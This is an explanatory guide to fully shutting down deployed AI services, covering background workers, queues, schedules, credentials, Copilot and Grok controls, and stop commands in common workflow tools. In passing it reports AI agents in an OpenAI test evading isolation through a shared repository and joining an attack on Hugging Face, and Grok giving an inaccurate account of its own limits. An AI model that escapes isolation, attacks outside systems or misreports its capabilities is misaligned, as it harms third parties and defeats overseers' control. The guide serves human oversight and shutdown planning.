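# Shutting down a deployed AI service, including the processes behind its interface

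## What an AI service consists of and what "off" can mean

A deployed AI service, such as a company assistant or a customer chatbot, is a group of programs built around an AI model. People use it through an interface, such as a chat window, a toolbar button or a bot in a messaging app. Background processes run even when no one is using the service. They copy documents into a search index, run scheduled jobs, work through stored tasks and exchange data with other systems. Shutting down the service requires stopping all of these programs, because closing an interface stops only the requests people make through it.

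In an invented example, a company runs an AI assistant for its staff. Employees reach it through a web chat and a messaging bot, and other company software reaches it through an API, an address where programs submit requests. A crawler, a program that reads documents and records what has changed, makes a small pass through the company's files every 15 minutes and a full pass at 02:00. The assistant also runs 38 scheduled workflows, one monthly and the rest daily or weekly. Eight programs called workers take tasks from a queue, which holds 1,200.

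Suppose an administrator switches off an assistant's web chat at 10:00 on a Monday. Its eight worker processes keep running, and at 30 seconds per task they finish 16 tasks a minute. If no new tasks arrive, they empty the queue at 11:15, after making 3,600 calls to other systems at three per task. The messaging bot still answers. By 02:00 on Tuesday, 64 small crawls have run and the full crawl is starting. An employee who saw the chat disappear could reasonably believe that the assistant had been off for those 16 hours.

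### From a question to an answer

Suppose that on the Monday morning, before the switch-off, an employee asked in the web chat when the contract with a printing firm ends and requested a calendar reminder a month before. The chat window sends the request to the API, which passes it to the orchestrator, an ordinary program that manages traffic to and from the model. The orchestrator searches the index, a searchable copy or numerical representation of the company's documents, and finds the contract. It may also read stored memory, such as the employee's saved preferences. It then combines the request, the contract passages and its own standing instructions into one text and sends it to the model.

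By itself, the model can only return text. Here the text includes a request to create a calendar entry, in a format that the orchestrator can process. The orchestrator creates the entry through a connector, the link between the assistant and the calendar system. The connector presents a credential, here an access token valid for 60 minutes, to show that it may act on the employee's account. The orchestrator reports the result to the model, which writes the final reply, and the chat window displays it. Logs record the steps.

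Commercial assistants follow much the same path. When an app sends a prompt to Copilot, Microsoft's assistant in Word, Outlook and its other office programs, the software first adds relevant material that the user already has permission to see, a step Microsoft calls grounding. The model's answer then goes through security and privacy checks, and sometimes further data retrieval, before it reaches the app. TechTarget's *Microsoft 365 Copilot features and architecture explained* says that the orchestrator fetches content, filters malicious material and handles the model's standing instructions. Andrew Connell's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* divides Copilot into four components: user experience, orchestrator, knowledge and skills, and the underlying model.

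That division is useful for learning how Copilot answers a question, but it is a poor checklist for a shutdown because it starts with a person typing and doesn't list triggers, queues, workers or credentials separately.

### A job that starts with nobody present

One of the example assistant's workflows runs every weekday at 07:00. It reads the supplier emails that arrived overnight, updates a table of orders and posts a summary to the purchasing team. A scheduler starts the workflow by adding a task to the queue, and a free worker takes the task and calls the orchestrator. The run then follows the usual path through the index, model, connectors, credentials and logs. Because the workflow doesn't use the web chat, the purchasing team still gets its summary on Tuesday morning, 21 hours after the administrator closed the chat.

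Consumer products now do this too. When OpenAI introduced scheduled tasks in ChatGPT, Popular Science's *How to use tasks and reminders inside ChatGPT* noted that they run whether or not the user is online. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a new Gmail message, a post in a Slack channel or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) can now also start a task. A user's event-triggered tasks can together run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. They can read from connected apps and act in them, within the permissions the user or administrator has granted, though an action that sends a message or changes outside data may wait for approval.

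Some of these jobs are created without anyone asking for them. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update task, and OpenAI's help page has an entry for users who wonder where it came from. Asking staff what they scheduled would miss such a job.

### Why so much happens in the background

One reason is speed, because an answer could take hours if the example assistant had to open every company document for each question. The crawler reads the documents in advance, so the orchestrator only has to quickly search the index. Copilot uses a semantic index, which finds documents by meaning, for the same purpose.

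Background work also protects tasks against crashes. A program that held its tasks only in working memory would lose them when it failed. A queue keeps each task in storage until a worker reports that the task is finished, so another worker can take over if the first one fails. A supervising program commonly restarts the failed worker within seconds. Workflow engines extend this protection to long jobs by recording each completed step. These features are good engineering, but they get in the way of a shutdown because the supervising program may treat a worker that an engineer stopped on purpose as one that crashed, and restart it.

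To avoid the cost of building everything twice, a company that wants its assistant in both a web chat and a messaging bot would rather maintain one orchestrator and one index for both. Microsoft's Copilot Chat, for example, has entry points in a dedicated app, on the web, and in Edge, Outlook and Teams. Removing one leaves the others connected to the same service.

### Six meanings of "off"

People use "off" for at least six different conditions. The table sets out what each one leaves running.

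| Condition | What changes | What still runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | A button or icon disappears from a screen | Everything, including chat by any other route |
| Blocked for some users | The service rejects requests from chosen accounts | Chat for everyone else, and the background processes |
| Paused | A job or worker stops for now and keeps its settings | Every part that nobody paused; credentials remain valid |
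| Disabled for new work | The service accepts no new tasks or schedules | Tasks already in the queue and schedules that already exist |
| Terminated | A running process ends at once, perhaps halfway through a task | Triggers and supervising programs that can start it again |
| Deleted | Someone removes a program, a job or stored data | Copies elsewhere, and any program that can recreate the deleted item |

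Termination is less final than it sounds, as the example assistant shows. If an engineer ends all eight workers at 10:00, up to eight tasks stop partway, each with some of its three outside calls made and some not. One may have sent an email without recording it. The other 1,192 tasks are still in storage, where the next worker to start can pick them up.

### Icons, checkboxes and blocks in Copilot

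In Microsoft's office programs, hiding Copilot does not turn it off. According to Microsoft's support page, users who remove the Copilot icon from the ribbon, the strip of buttons at the top of the window, can still open Copilot in other ways, such as the shortcut menu. Clearing the "Enable Copilot" checkbox turns it off, but only for one app on one device. Someone who uses Word, Excel and PowerPoint on two computers has to clear six checkboxes, and clearing each one also removes Copilot for anyone else who uses that computer. The web, iOS and Android versions of those three programs have no such control. Outlook has a different switch, which applies to the account on every device.

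These instructions apply to people signed in with a personal Microsoft account. Employers have their own controls, which Microsoft described in an administrator guide current in May 2026. An administrator can unpin Copilot Chat from Outlook and Teams, but this only hides it, and users can still open it at its web address. To block it in the Copilot app, Teams, Outlook and on the web, the administrator restricts the Copilot app under "Integrated Apps" in the admin center, for everyone or for chosen groups. Edge has separate settings. Microsoft does not support filtering Copilot's addresses on the company network and warns that doing so can make the surrounding applications fail.

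The Integrated Apps block was still the main control in September. Asböck (2026) tested it that month in *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat* and found that it turned Copilot Chat off for the restricted users. Asböck also got error messages where Microsoft had apparently forgotten that a Copilot integration existed. Under a change that Microsoft (2026) announced in July, blocked users still see Chat in the Copilot app's menu, but get a notice that it is unavailable when they select it. The presence or absence of an icon is therefore weak evidence of whether Copilot is on.

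Asböck describes a second, narrower option that removes Work IQ chat, which draws on an organisation's emails and files, but leaves Copilot running inside the office programs and in Teams meetings. Individual users also have their own Work IQ switch, which is narrower still. According to Microsoft's *What can Copilot do?*, turning it off stops Copilot from drawing on work data for its answers, but Copilot may still use the person's work profile, saved preferences and writing style.

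Controls can also stop working without anyone in the organisation changing them. Between mid-August and late September 2026, Microsoft stopped applying two older settings that had restricted Copilot Chat in its mobile app, and the affected users regained access by default. In Edge, the documentation conflicts. The May guide names a policy called HubsSidebarEnabled as the way to disable Copilot Chat in the browser entirely. Topedia Blog's *New Intune policy to disable the Copilot Chat button in Edge* (2025) reported that from version 141 this policy no longer affects whether the Copilot button appears. For removing access, the same guide points to what appears to be the newer icon policy, but Microsoft's entry for that policy describes only whether an icon shows in the toolbar. An administrator who followed the guide could therefore hide the button without having proof that access was blocked.

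Installing or removing the Copilot app is separate from blocking Copilot's features. Windows Latest reported in 2026 that the app installs itself on eligible Windows computers. Office policies that block Copilot's features do not prevent this installation, which needs its own opt-out. In *How to disable Copilot in Microsoft 365 for an organization?*, on a Microsoft forum, Bereket (2026) described uninstalling the app and still finding Copilot inside the office programs. This is one user's account, but it is to be expected when several interfaces lead to one service.

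### Jobs that outlast the switch

Copilot's scheduled prompts, which are requests that a user sets to run at fixed times, show that "off" can mean disabled only for new work. In May 2026 an administrator could disable the feature through a policy on "optional connected experiences". According to Microsoft, users then lost the icon and the menu for managing their prompts, but prompts they had already scheduled kept running until their schedules finished. The policy therefore removed the screen on which users could have stopped those prompts. Prompts from the feature's public preview ran in a separate workflow tool, Power Automate, and did not appear on Copilot's own list.

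In August, Microsoft (2026) moved scheduled prompts under a different policy and advised organisations that had relied on the old one to review their settings. Microsoft confirmed that existing prompts keep running through the move, but did not specify what happens to them when an administrator disables the feature under the new policy. Until a test shows otherwise, it is prudent to assume that they continue.

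Individual users have clearer choices. Microsoft's *Updates to Scheduled Prompts in Copilot Chat* describes the current version, in which "Pause" stops a task and moves it to an inactive list, and "Delete" removes it so that it no longer runs. ChatGPT also lets users pause or delete a task. Deleting the task leaves its conversation in place, while deleting the conversation only pauses the task. If the user shared the task by link, deleting the link does not affect copies that other people have already made, which run in their own accounts with their own permissions.

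A deleted model can return if an updater is still running. Google's Chrome browser stores an AI model of about 4 gigabytes on the user's computer. Security researcher Alexander Hanff, quoted by Windows Central, found that Chrome downloads the file again if the user deletes it. By the time the article appeared, Google had already begun rolling out a Chrome setting to turn off or remove the model.

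Edge can likewise keep a local model, and in October 2026 Microsoft was testing a switch for it in Canary, the browser's early test version. Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge's AI*, described the switch as a way to disable on-device AI features but said it was unclear exactly what it turns off. Five days later, Windows 11 Forum's *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Microsoft Edge* described the same setting as controlling whether Edge saves AI models on the device. The setting is off by default, and features that depend on local models "might not work" without it. The two descriptions give "off" different meanings, stopping a function and preventing a file from being stored.

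Administrators have two further policies for the same local model. One controls whether Edge downloads it, and the other controls whether web pages may use the browser's built-in AI functions, which is allowed by default. None of these settings controls the Copilot button, which has its own switch in the same settings menu.

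## Listing what runs and choosing the order of shutdown

When one product has this many separate switches, an administrator who starts by turning things off will probably miss some. It is safer to start from a list of everything that runs and the control that stops each item. An emergency may leave only minutes to write this list, so an organisation should draw it up while the service is working normally and update it whenever someone adds a connector or a workflow.

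### Five searches

Knowledge of what is running is usually spread across the organization. The IT department knows the interfaces, the finance department sees the invoices, and perhaps only the person who built a workflow remembers that it exists. Searching from five starting points catches most of what any one department would miss.

A search by entrance covers every way a request can reach the service, which for the example assistant means the web chat, the messaging bot and the API. The person searching should try each one from an ordinary account, because an entrance may still work after its icon is removed. This search misses any process that starts without a request.

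A search by trigger means reading the scheduler's settings, the list of events that start a job, and the rules by which a supervising program restarts workers. Reading settings works better than watching activity, because someone who watched the example assistant for a week would see 37 of its 38 workflows run and would probably miss the monthly one.

To search by credential, an administrator lists every password, key and token issued to the service and checks which program last used each. This can find a script that has no interface and appears in no company scheduler, such as one that a former employee left running with the company's model key. The search can miss jobs that run under an employee's own login.

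A search by data store lists the programs that can read from or write to the index, the queue, the stored memory and the logs. It finds crawlers and other applications that share the index, but it misses jobs that store nothing.

Finally, a search by bill checks charges from the model provider, the cloud host and software vendors. It can reveal a forgotten test copy because somebody still pays for the computing it uses. Invoices arrive late, though, and a fixed-price licence costs the same whether or not anything runs under it. Even so, a licence can help identify a service's components. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exerting Control Over Individual Copilot for Microsoft 365 Components* showed in April 2024 that one Copilot licence covered eight "service plans", units that an administrator could switch on or off. Three were for features that people used directly, and five were for background or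 administrative functions, such as the semantic index and connectors. A search by entrance alone would have missed most of those five.

Anything that turns up in even one search goes on the list. Each new item then needs its own check, because a workflow may hold a credential that leads to another program. Searching can stop when a full round adds nothing, although that doesn't prove the list is complete.

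### The entrances that stayed open on Grok

In January 2026, Elon Musk's social network X restricted an image function of the chatbot Grok at some access points but left it available at others. Since late December, users had been asking Grok's public account on X to alter photos of real people to show them undressed or in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. By their conservative estimate, 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images that more than 23,000 showed children.

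On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users. CNN (2026) reported the next day that the limit seemed to apply only when someone tagged Grok in a post on X. Any user could still edit a picture with the "edit image" button on X, and Grok's separate website and app still generated images for free.

X went further on 14 January, announcing that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Where such images are illegal, it would also block people from generating them "via the Grok account and in Grok in X". Matthews (2026) noted in The Washington Times that X did not mention the standalone Grok site in the announcement. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, told Wired that Grok Imagine, the image and video tool, would still put a person from an uploaded photo in a bikini.

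Users could also post material from the open entrances to the restricted one. Cristina Diciu reported for the British broadcaster LBC that Guardian journalists had used the standalone app to turn photos of clothed women into clips of them stripping to bikinis. The journalists could then post the clips on X with no sign of moderation.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the largest of the reporters' tests. Nine reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. According to the fuller text in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. By then the public X account was no longer producing such images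 in the same volume. With so few prompts, the fall from 82% to 67% is too small to establish that anything had changed between the two rounds, and neither X nor Grok's developer, xAI, answered questions about it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

The restriction was incomplete inside X as well. On 26 January, CBS News reported in *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* that the edits still worked in the standalone app and for verified X users in the UK, the US and the EU. CBS News tested them on a photo of a reporter who had agreed to the test.

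One refusal is weak evidence that a function is off, and a chatbot's description of its own limits is even weaker evidence. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a Euronews prompt that Grok refused on 20 January. Its reply also said that nobody could reliably generate such images through it any more. The day before, AI Forensics had analysed 2,000 user conversations and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity.

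It is unclear whether xAI overlooked the other entrances or chose to leave them open. Either way, a search by entrance would have found at least five: the tagged account, the edit button, Grok inside X, the website and the app. The European Commission's investigation, which opened on 26 January, had a similar gap. A spokesperson told CBS News that it covered Grok's integration into X but not the standalone app, because the Digital Services Act regulates only designated platforms. In December, the week a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the investigation as a test of enforcement.

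### What to record about each item

Each entry on the list should name an owner who can explain the item, and should record the exact control that stops it, how long it takes to stop, and what will break. People often leave out the last two. Office 365 for IT Pros reported that when an administrator removed a Copilot feature from a user's licence in 2024, the change took up to fifteen minutes to reach browser apps and a few hours to reach desktop apps. The same article advised against disabling most of the background plans, because nobody could be sure how that would affect the apps people used. If nobody knows what stopping an item will break, it is worth testing before an emergency.

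Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires the company's developers to describe how features can be turned off and how long each change takes to reach every endpoint, meaning every place where the feature is in use (Oren Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

The table fills in the list for the example assistant. The owners are invented, and so are any times not already given in the example.

| Item | Owner | Stop control | How long the stop takes | What stopping it breaks |
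|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat | Service desk | Access rule that rejects every account | 1 minute | Staff can't ask questions in the browser |
| Messaging bot | Workplace tools team | Bot setting in the messaging app's admin page | 5 minutes | Questions in team channels go unanswered |
| API | Platform team | Rule that rejects incoming requests | 1 minute | Other company software receives errors |
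| Small and full crawls | Search team | Crawl schedule, and a command that ends a running pass | 1 minute | New and changed documents don't reach the index |
| 38 scheduled workflows | The department that created each one | Scheduler setting | 1 minute for future starts; tasks already in the queue remain | Reports and updates, such as purchasing's 07:00 summary |
| Queue | Platform team | Setting that refuses new tasks | 1 minute | Programs that submit tasks receive errors |
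| Eight workers | Platform team | Worker count of zero in the supervising program | Up to 30 seconds if current tasks finish | Queued tasks wait |
| Access tokens | Security team | Revocation for each connector | Up to 60 minutes if the tokens simply expire | Calendar, email and every other connected system |
| Index | Search team | Setting that refuses searches and updates | 1 minute | Answers no longer draw on company documents |
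| Account with the model provider | Platform team | Withdrawal of the company's model key | 5 minutes | Any other program that uses the same key |

The workflows take up 38 rows in the full list. No single owner can say how long each one can be down, because purchasing may manage without its summary for a day, while the monthly workflow might feed a report with a legal deadline.

### Six places to halt an agent

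Other companies hold some of the controls that matter. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, identifies six places where someone can halt a running agentic system, an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. In the table, "the program" means the software that acts on the model's output, which is mainly the orchestrator in the example assistant.

| Site | What a halt achieves | What survives it | Who usually controls it |
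|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It generates no further output | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The program loses access to a tool | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program stops running there | The model, and the possibility of starting the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
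| The model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The program, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| Compute hardware | Access to processors ends | Processors already in use, because export controls cover their acquisition and not their operation | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | The equipment shuts down | Effects on other systems; the logs may be corrupted | Utility or data centre |

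The company behind the example assistant can act alone at the tool interfaces and, unless a cloud operator runs the machine, at the program's server. To stop the model, it can withdraw its own key or ask the provider for help, so the provider's emergency contact belongs on the list. Even an instant response from the provider would leave work in progress, because the orchestrator could still make up to 24 calls if the model had already requested all three for each of the eight current tasks.

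Perez warns against treating the numbering of the sites in the table as a shutdown sequence. That order would start with a call to another company and end with cutting the power, which can destroy the logs needed to reconstruct what happened. The six sites also don't cover every case. During an OpenAI security test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared repository of software components, which they had permission to read but not to change. Perez counts that channel as a further place to intervene. A search by data store could find such a channel if the searcher tests who is able to write to the store as well as who is allowed to.

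Perez also argues that ordinary measures against the program, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, will stop the system whatever the model produces, because a model only produces requests. This is convincing for the example assistant, whose orchestrator is the model's only route to other systems, but less so for agents that can obtain credentials or start programs themselves. In the July test the agents reached the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A list drawn up before the test would not have included Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, without knowing where it came from.

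A halt at any of the six sites does not undo past actions, such as sending emails, making payments and changing records. The person in charge of the shutdown therefore needs a second list, of effects to repair, drawn mainly from the logs.

### Immediate halt, controlled halt or draining

Engineers who design machines face a similar choice about how to stop them. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts the options into three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* defines for the company's robots. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the robot to an orderly stop and then removes power. Category 2 stops the robot but leaves the power on. Schneider Electric describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop and bases the choice of category on a risk assessment and what the machine has to do. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*,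 categories 0 and 1 are suitable when there is danger, but category 2 is not.

Software has rough equivalents of these three categories. In an immediate halt, like category 0, an engineer ends every worker at once. In a controlled halt, like category 1, the workers take no new tasks and finish the current one before the engineer ends them and withdraws their access. In a pause, like category 2, the workers stay loaded and their credentials stay valid. A pause is a poor choice in an emergency because one command, or one mistake, restarts everything. Draining, in which workers carry on until the queue is empty, has no equivalent among the categories.

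For the example assistant, an immediate halt leaves up to eight tasks unfinished. A controlled halt takes up to 30 seconds and allows up to 24 more calls to other systems, but leaves no task half done. Draining takes the full 75 minutes and allows all 3,600 calls.

If the service is causing harm, the decision depends on what those 24 calls might do. If the assistant is emailing confidential contracts to the wrong customers, the engineer should halt it immediately, because another 24 emails would be much worse than eight unfinished tasks that someone has to check by hand. If it is only putting the wrong titles on calendar entries, 30 more seconds will do little damage.

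A controlled halt is preferable because an abrupt one can leave records half-written. If a worker stops after updating the order table but before emailing the supplier, the table shows an order that the supplier has never seen. Perez describes a greater danger in chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process controls, so operators shut equipment down in a set order. Some machines have both kinds of stop. An escalator may slow gently for an ordinary halt, but its emergency button stops it at once, and pressing it needlessly can injure riders. A controlled halt in software also needs a time limit, perhaps 60 seconds for the example assistant, after which the engineer ends any worker that is stuck.

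Draining the queue makes sense when people depend on the queued work and the work is harmless, as when a company retires an old assistant. Operators need to block new tasks, or the queue may never empty, and keep credentials working until the queued tasks finish. If the security team stopped renewing the example assistant's 60-minute tokens at 10:00, the last would expire by 11:00 with at least 240 tasks still in the queue.

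People may need a fallback as well as a gentle stop. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to regain capacity. For an office assistant, the fallback may only require arranging for someone to read the supplier emails each morning.

An administrator can stop different parts of the service in different ways. The same shutdown can cut off outgoing email immediately, let the workers finish updating the order table, and leave a harmless batch of document summaries to drain.

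### A default order

When nothing suggests continuing harm, the following order suits most controlled shutdowns.

1. Save the logs. Copy them to storage that the assistant cannot change, and keep logging switched on, because the shutdown itself needs a record.
2. Block new work at every entrance and at the queue. Otherwise tasks keep arriving while the workers are trying to finish.
3. Disable the triggers, including any rule that restarts stopped workers. If they stay on, a crawl may begin during the shutdown, or the supervising program may replace the workers as they stop.
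4. Halt the workers, letting each one finish its current task within the time limit.
5. Revoke the credentials. The workers needed them until now, to complete and record their tasks. Revocation also catches programs missing from the list, which fail the next time they try to use a revoked credential.
6. Stop indexing. The crawler has already lost its schedule and its access, so what remains is to end any running pass and block updates to the index. This can usually wait because the crawler changes nothing outside the index. If the problem is that it is copying documents it shouldn't, it has to stop much earlier.
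7. Notify users and the owners of connected systems. Before this point, a message that the assistant is off would be untrue. In a planned shutdown, people who depend on the service also need a warning beforehand.

Saving the logs first delays the shutdown. If the workers keep running during a five-minute copy, the example assistant completes another 80 tasks and makes 240 more calls. When harm is continuing, the administrator should start the copy and halt the workers without waiting for the copy to finish. Halting a worker loses, at most, the few log entries it had not yet saved.

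Sometimes the company should revoke credentials before stopping processes. If someone outside the company has stolen a key, halting the company's own worker processes leaves the thief's program running. The same applies when a program is doing damage and nobody can find it, or when it runs on a server the company doesn't control. If all the harm passes through one connector, revoking a single credential may be enough, and the rest of the service can stay up.

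Revoking credentials early interrupts tasks partway through, and the queue may hand them to other workers, which fail in turn until someone halts the workers. Because a program that loses one tool may try another, the security team should revoke every credential that permits the harmful action. If the assistant can send messages through both the email connector and the messaging bot, the team should revoke the credentials for both. The logging system and the administrators need separate credentials, or the revocation will lock out the people carrying out the shutdown.

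## Stopping scheduled jobs, queues and running workflows

Disabling the triggers and halting the workers are two steps in the default order, and each can take several commands. A scheduled job can exist in three forms at once: a stored schedule, tasks waiting in a queue, and a running program. None of these depends on the interface. Even if an employee set up the example assistant's 07:00 workflow through the web chat, the scheduler saved the time and instructions in its own storage and doesn't need the chat to run the workflow.

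Most scheduling software has a "pause", "suspend" or "disable" control, which usually prevents future runs but lets current ones continue. Ending a current run takes a second command, and clearing the queue may take a third.

### The 75 minutes, and how to shorten them

If only the web chat is turned off, the example assistant keeps working through its queue until 11:15. Its 8 workers need 75 minutes to finish 1,200 tasks at 30 seconds each (1,200 × 30 ÷ 8 = 4,500 seconds). Any workflow that starts in the meantime adds more tasks.

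The table compares an administrator's other options at 10:00, in a case where each worker finishes its current task and nobody submits tasks through the messaging bot or the API.

| Action at 10:00 | Last action from the existing queue | Calls to other systems after 10:00 | Tasks left in storage | New scheduled work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat off only | 11:15 | 3,600 | None | Runs as usual |
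| Triggers disabled as well | 11:15 | 3,600 | None | None |
| Workers halted as well | 10:00:30 | Up to 24 | 1,192 | Joins the queue and waits |
| Both | 10:00:30 | Up to 24 | 1,192 | None |

Disabling the triggers makes no difference before 11:15, because tasks already in the queue can run without the schedule that created them. Halting the workers removes more than 99% of the calls, so it is the more urgent step when the assistant is doing harm. Halting them may not be enough on its own, because a supervising program could restart them.

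The default order disables the triggers first, which slightly delays stopping the workers. If an engineer waits the full minute for the scheduler setting to take effect, the workers finish 16 more tasks during the wait, then up to eight still in progress. Together, these tasks make up to 72 calls, the last at 10:01:30. Sending both commands together avoids 48 of those calls. Neither command stops the messaging bot, because it sends questions to the orchestrator without using the queue.

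### Five systems and their stop commands

The commands for stopping work depend on the software. Kubernetes runs programs across a group of servers and can start jobs at set times using CronJob. Celery distributes queued tasks to workers. Airflow schedules multi-step jobs, mostly for processing data. Temporal records each step of a workflow so it can resume after a crash. Azure Logic Apps is Microsoft's tool for linking office programs and other services.

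| System and action | Future runs | Queued work | Work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes: suspend the CronJob | Don't start | Jobs already created go ahead | Continues |
| Kubernetes: suspend one Job | Start on schedule | That Job starts nothing more | Ends after a grace period |
| Kubernetes: delete the CronJob | Don't start | Ends | Ends |
| Celery: cancel a queue's consumers | New tasks join the queue | Waits | Continues |
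| Celery: revoke a task | Other tasks go ahead | Workers skip the revoked task | Continues, unless the operator adds "terminate" |
| Celery: warm shutdown of the workers | New tasks join the queue | Waits for the next worker | Finishes |
| Celery: cold shutdown of the workers | New tasks join the queue | Waits for the next worker | Stops, perhaps halfway |
| Celery: purge | New tasks can still arrive | Disappears, except for tasks that workers already hold | Continues |
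| Airflow: pause a job | Start only by hand | Later steps may wait | Current steps finish |
| Airflow: mark a run as failed | Start on schedule | That run's remaining steps don't start | Stops |
| Temporal: pause a schedule | Start only by hand | Workflows already started go ahead | Continues |
| Temporal: pause a workflow | Start on schedule | Its next steps wait | Current step continues |
| Temporal: cancel a workflow | Start on schedule | Cleanup steps can run | Current step stops only if it reports progress |
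| Temporal: terminate a workflow | Start on schedule | No further steps start | Current step may continue |
| Logic Apps: disable a workflow | Don't start | Runs until finished | Runs until finished |
| Logic Apps: cancel a run | Start on schedule | Other runs go ahead | That run ends |

#### Kubernetes

Kubernetes splits a scheduled job into three objects. The CronJob holds the schedule, a Job represents one run, and a Pod contains the running program. Setting the CronJob's `suspend` field to true stops it from creating Jobs but, according to the Kubernetes documentation page *CronJob*, doesn't affect Jobs it has already started. Runs missed during a suspension may start as soon as someone lifts it.

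The same field has a stronger effect on a Job. Suspending a Job makes Kubernetes signal its running Pods to exit, with a grace period to save their progress or undo changes. An engineer who knows only one of these behaviours could easily misjudge the other.

Killing the Pod is a poor substitute for either command, because the Job treats the missing Pod as a failure and creates another, with up to six retries by default. To remove everything, the engineer runs `kubectl delete cronjob <name>`. This deletes the schedule and the Jobs and Pods that the CronJob created, according to Kubernetes' *Running Automated Tasks with a CronJob*.

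#### Celery

Celery stores waiting tasks in a separate program called a broker, and its workers collect some tasks before they are ready to run them. The command `celery -A proj purge`, where "proj" is the project's name, deletes the tasks waiting in the broker but not those that workers have already collected. When a worker stops after the purge, the broker sends its uncompleted tasks to the next available worker. Celery's documentation therefore advises stopping all the workers before purging. Debian's *celery-purge* (2026) warns that the command cannot be undone, so anyone who might need the tasks should save a copy first.

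Celery's *Workers Guide* describes several ways to stop a worker. The TERM signal begins a warm shutdown, in which the worker finishes its current tasks. The QUIT signal begins a cold shutdown, which ends them immediately. A soft shutdown is a warm shutdown with a time limit. It fits the 60-second limit suggested earlier for the example assistant, but it is off by default, so someone has to enable it before an emergency. The KILL signal is a last resort for a stuck worker, and it can leave the worker's child processes running.

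Revoking tasks in Celery is better suited to stopping a few bad tasks than a whole service. Workers keep the list of revoked tasks in memory, so the list is lost if they all restart, unless the operator has set Celery to save it to a file. The "terminate" option also stops a running task, but it kills the process, which may have started a different task by then. If two workers share a name, they receive commands in turn, so a revocation may reach only one of them.

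None of these commands stops Celery's own scheduler, a separate program called celery beat, which continues to add periodic tasks to the queue.

#### Airflow and Azure Logic Apps

An Airflow job is a DAG (directed acyclic graph), a set of steps with a fixed order. A draft of Airflow's documentation in *uranusjr commented on code in PR #28021* distinguishes pausing a DAG from deactivating it and from deleting its records. The scheduler does not start a paused DAG, but a person still can. An operator ends a running step by marking the step or the whole run as failed.

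People may also ask an AI assistant to operate Airflow. Glama's *pause_dag* describes a tool for this from Astronomer, which sells a hosted version of Airflow. The tool's instructions are for the assistant to use the pause command when someone asks it to "Stop DAG Y from running". Steps in progress will still finish, though the person may have wanted those stopped too.

When staff disable a workflow in Logic Apps, runs that are pending or in progress continue until they finish, according to Microsoft's *Edit and manage logic app workflows in the Azure portal*. This may take some time if there is a backlog. Staff can also resubmit earlier runs while the workflow is disabled. Microsoft warns that in the Standard version, disabling a workflow and stopping the whole logic app have different effects.

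Clearing the backlog requires the cancel command in Microsoft's *Workflow Runs*, which accepts only one run identifier at a time. Cancelling 100 pending runs therefore takes 100 commands, so it makes sense to script them in advance.

Some workflow engines also queue new work during a pause. In Hatchet, an event or a manual request still creates a run while the workflow is paused. According to Hatchet's *Pausing Workflows*, the run then waits in the queue until someone lifts the pause or its time limit expires.

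#### Temporal

Temporal is designed to keep a workflow going when the computers running it fail, so if an engineer kills one worker, another can continue from the last recorded step.

A Temporal workflow consists of code that decides what happens next and "activities" that do the work, such as sending an email. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* prevents new activities from starting but lets those in progress finish, and it does not report when the last one has finished. A cancellation sent during the pause takes effect only when the pause ends. Operators have to enable the feature beforehand, and it applies to one running workflow at a time. Temporal notes elsewhere that pausing a schedule does not affect workflows it has already started. If all 38 of the example assistant's workflows had a run in progress, pausing the runs would take 38 commands, and pausing their schedules would take another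 38.

Cancelling and terminating both close a workflow permanently. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* explains that a cancelled workflow can run cleanup code first, while a terminated one cannot. A cancellation reaches an activity only when the activity sends a heartbeat, a regular message that reports progress, so an activity that never sends one runs to completion.

When an engineer terminates a Temporal workflow, the server does not notify the workers, according to an answer in *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?* on Temporal's forum. An activity that sends email could therefore keep sending messages after the workflow's status has changed to "terminated". If the activity is causing the damage, the engineer also has to stop the worker.

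### Background requests and scheduled tasks in AI products

Some model requests also continue on the provider's servers after the program that made them disconnects. Providers offer this for answers that take a long time. The program submits the request, receives an identifier and collects the answer later. OpenAI's API has such a background mode, with a separate command to cancel a request by its identifier.

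If an engineer halts the orchestrator without cancelling its background requests, the usual result is an answer that nobody reads. The model's tool calls have no effect if no program is left to run them. The risk is greater if the provider also runs the tools, because its servers might then read or change outside data without the orchestrator. The orchestrator should save every request's identifier where the person in charge of a shutdown can find it.

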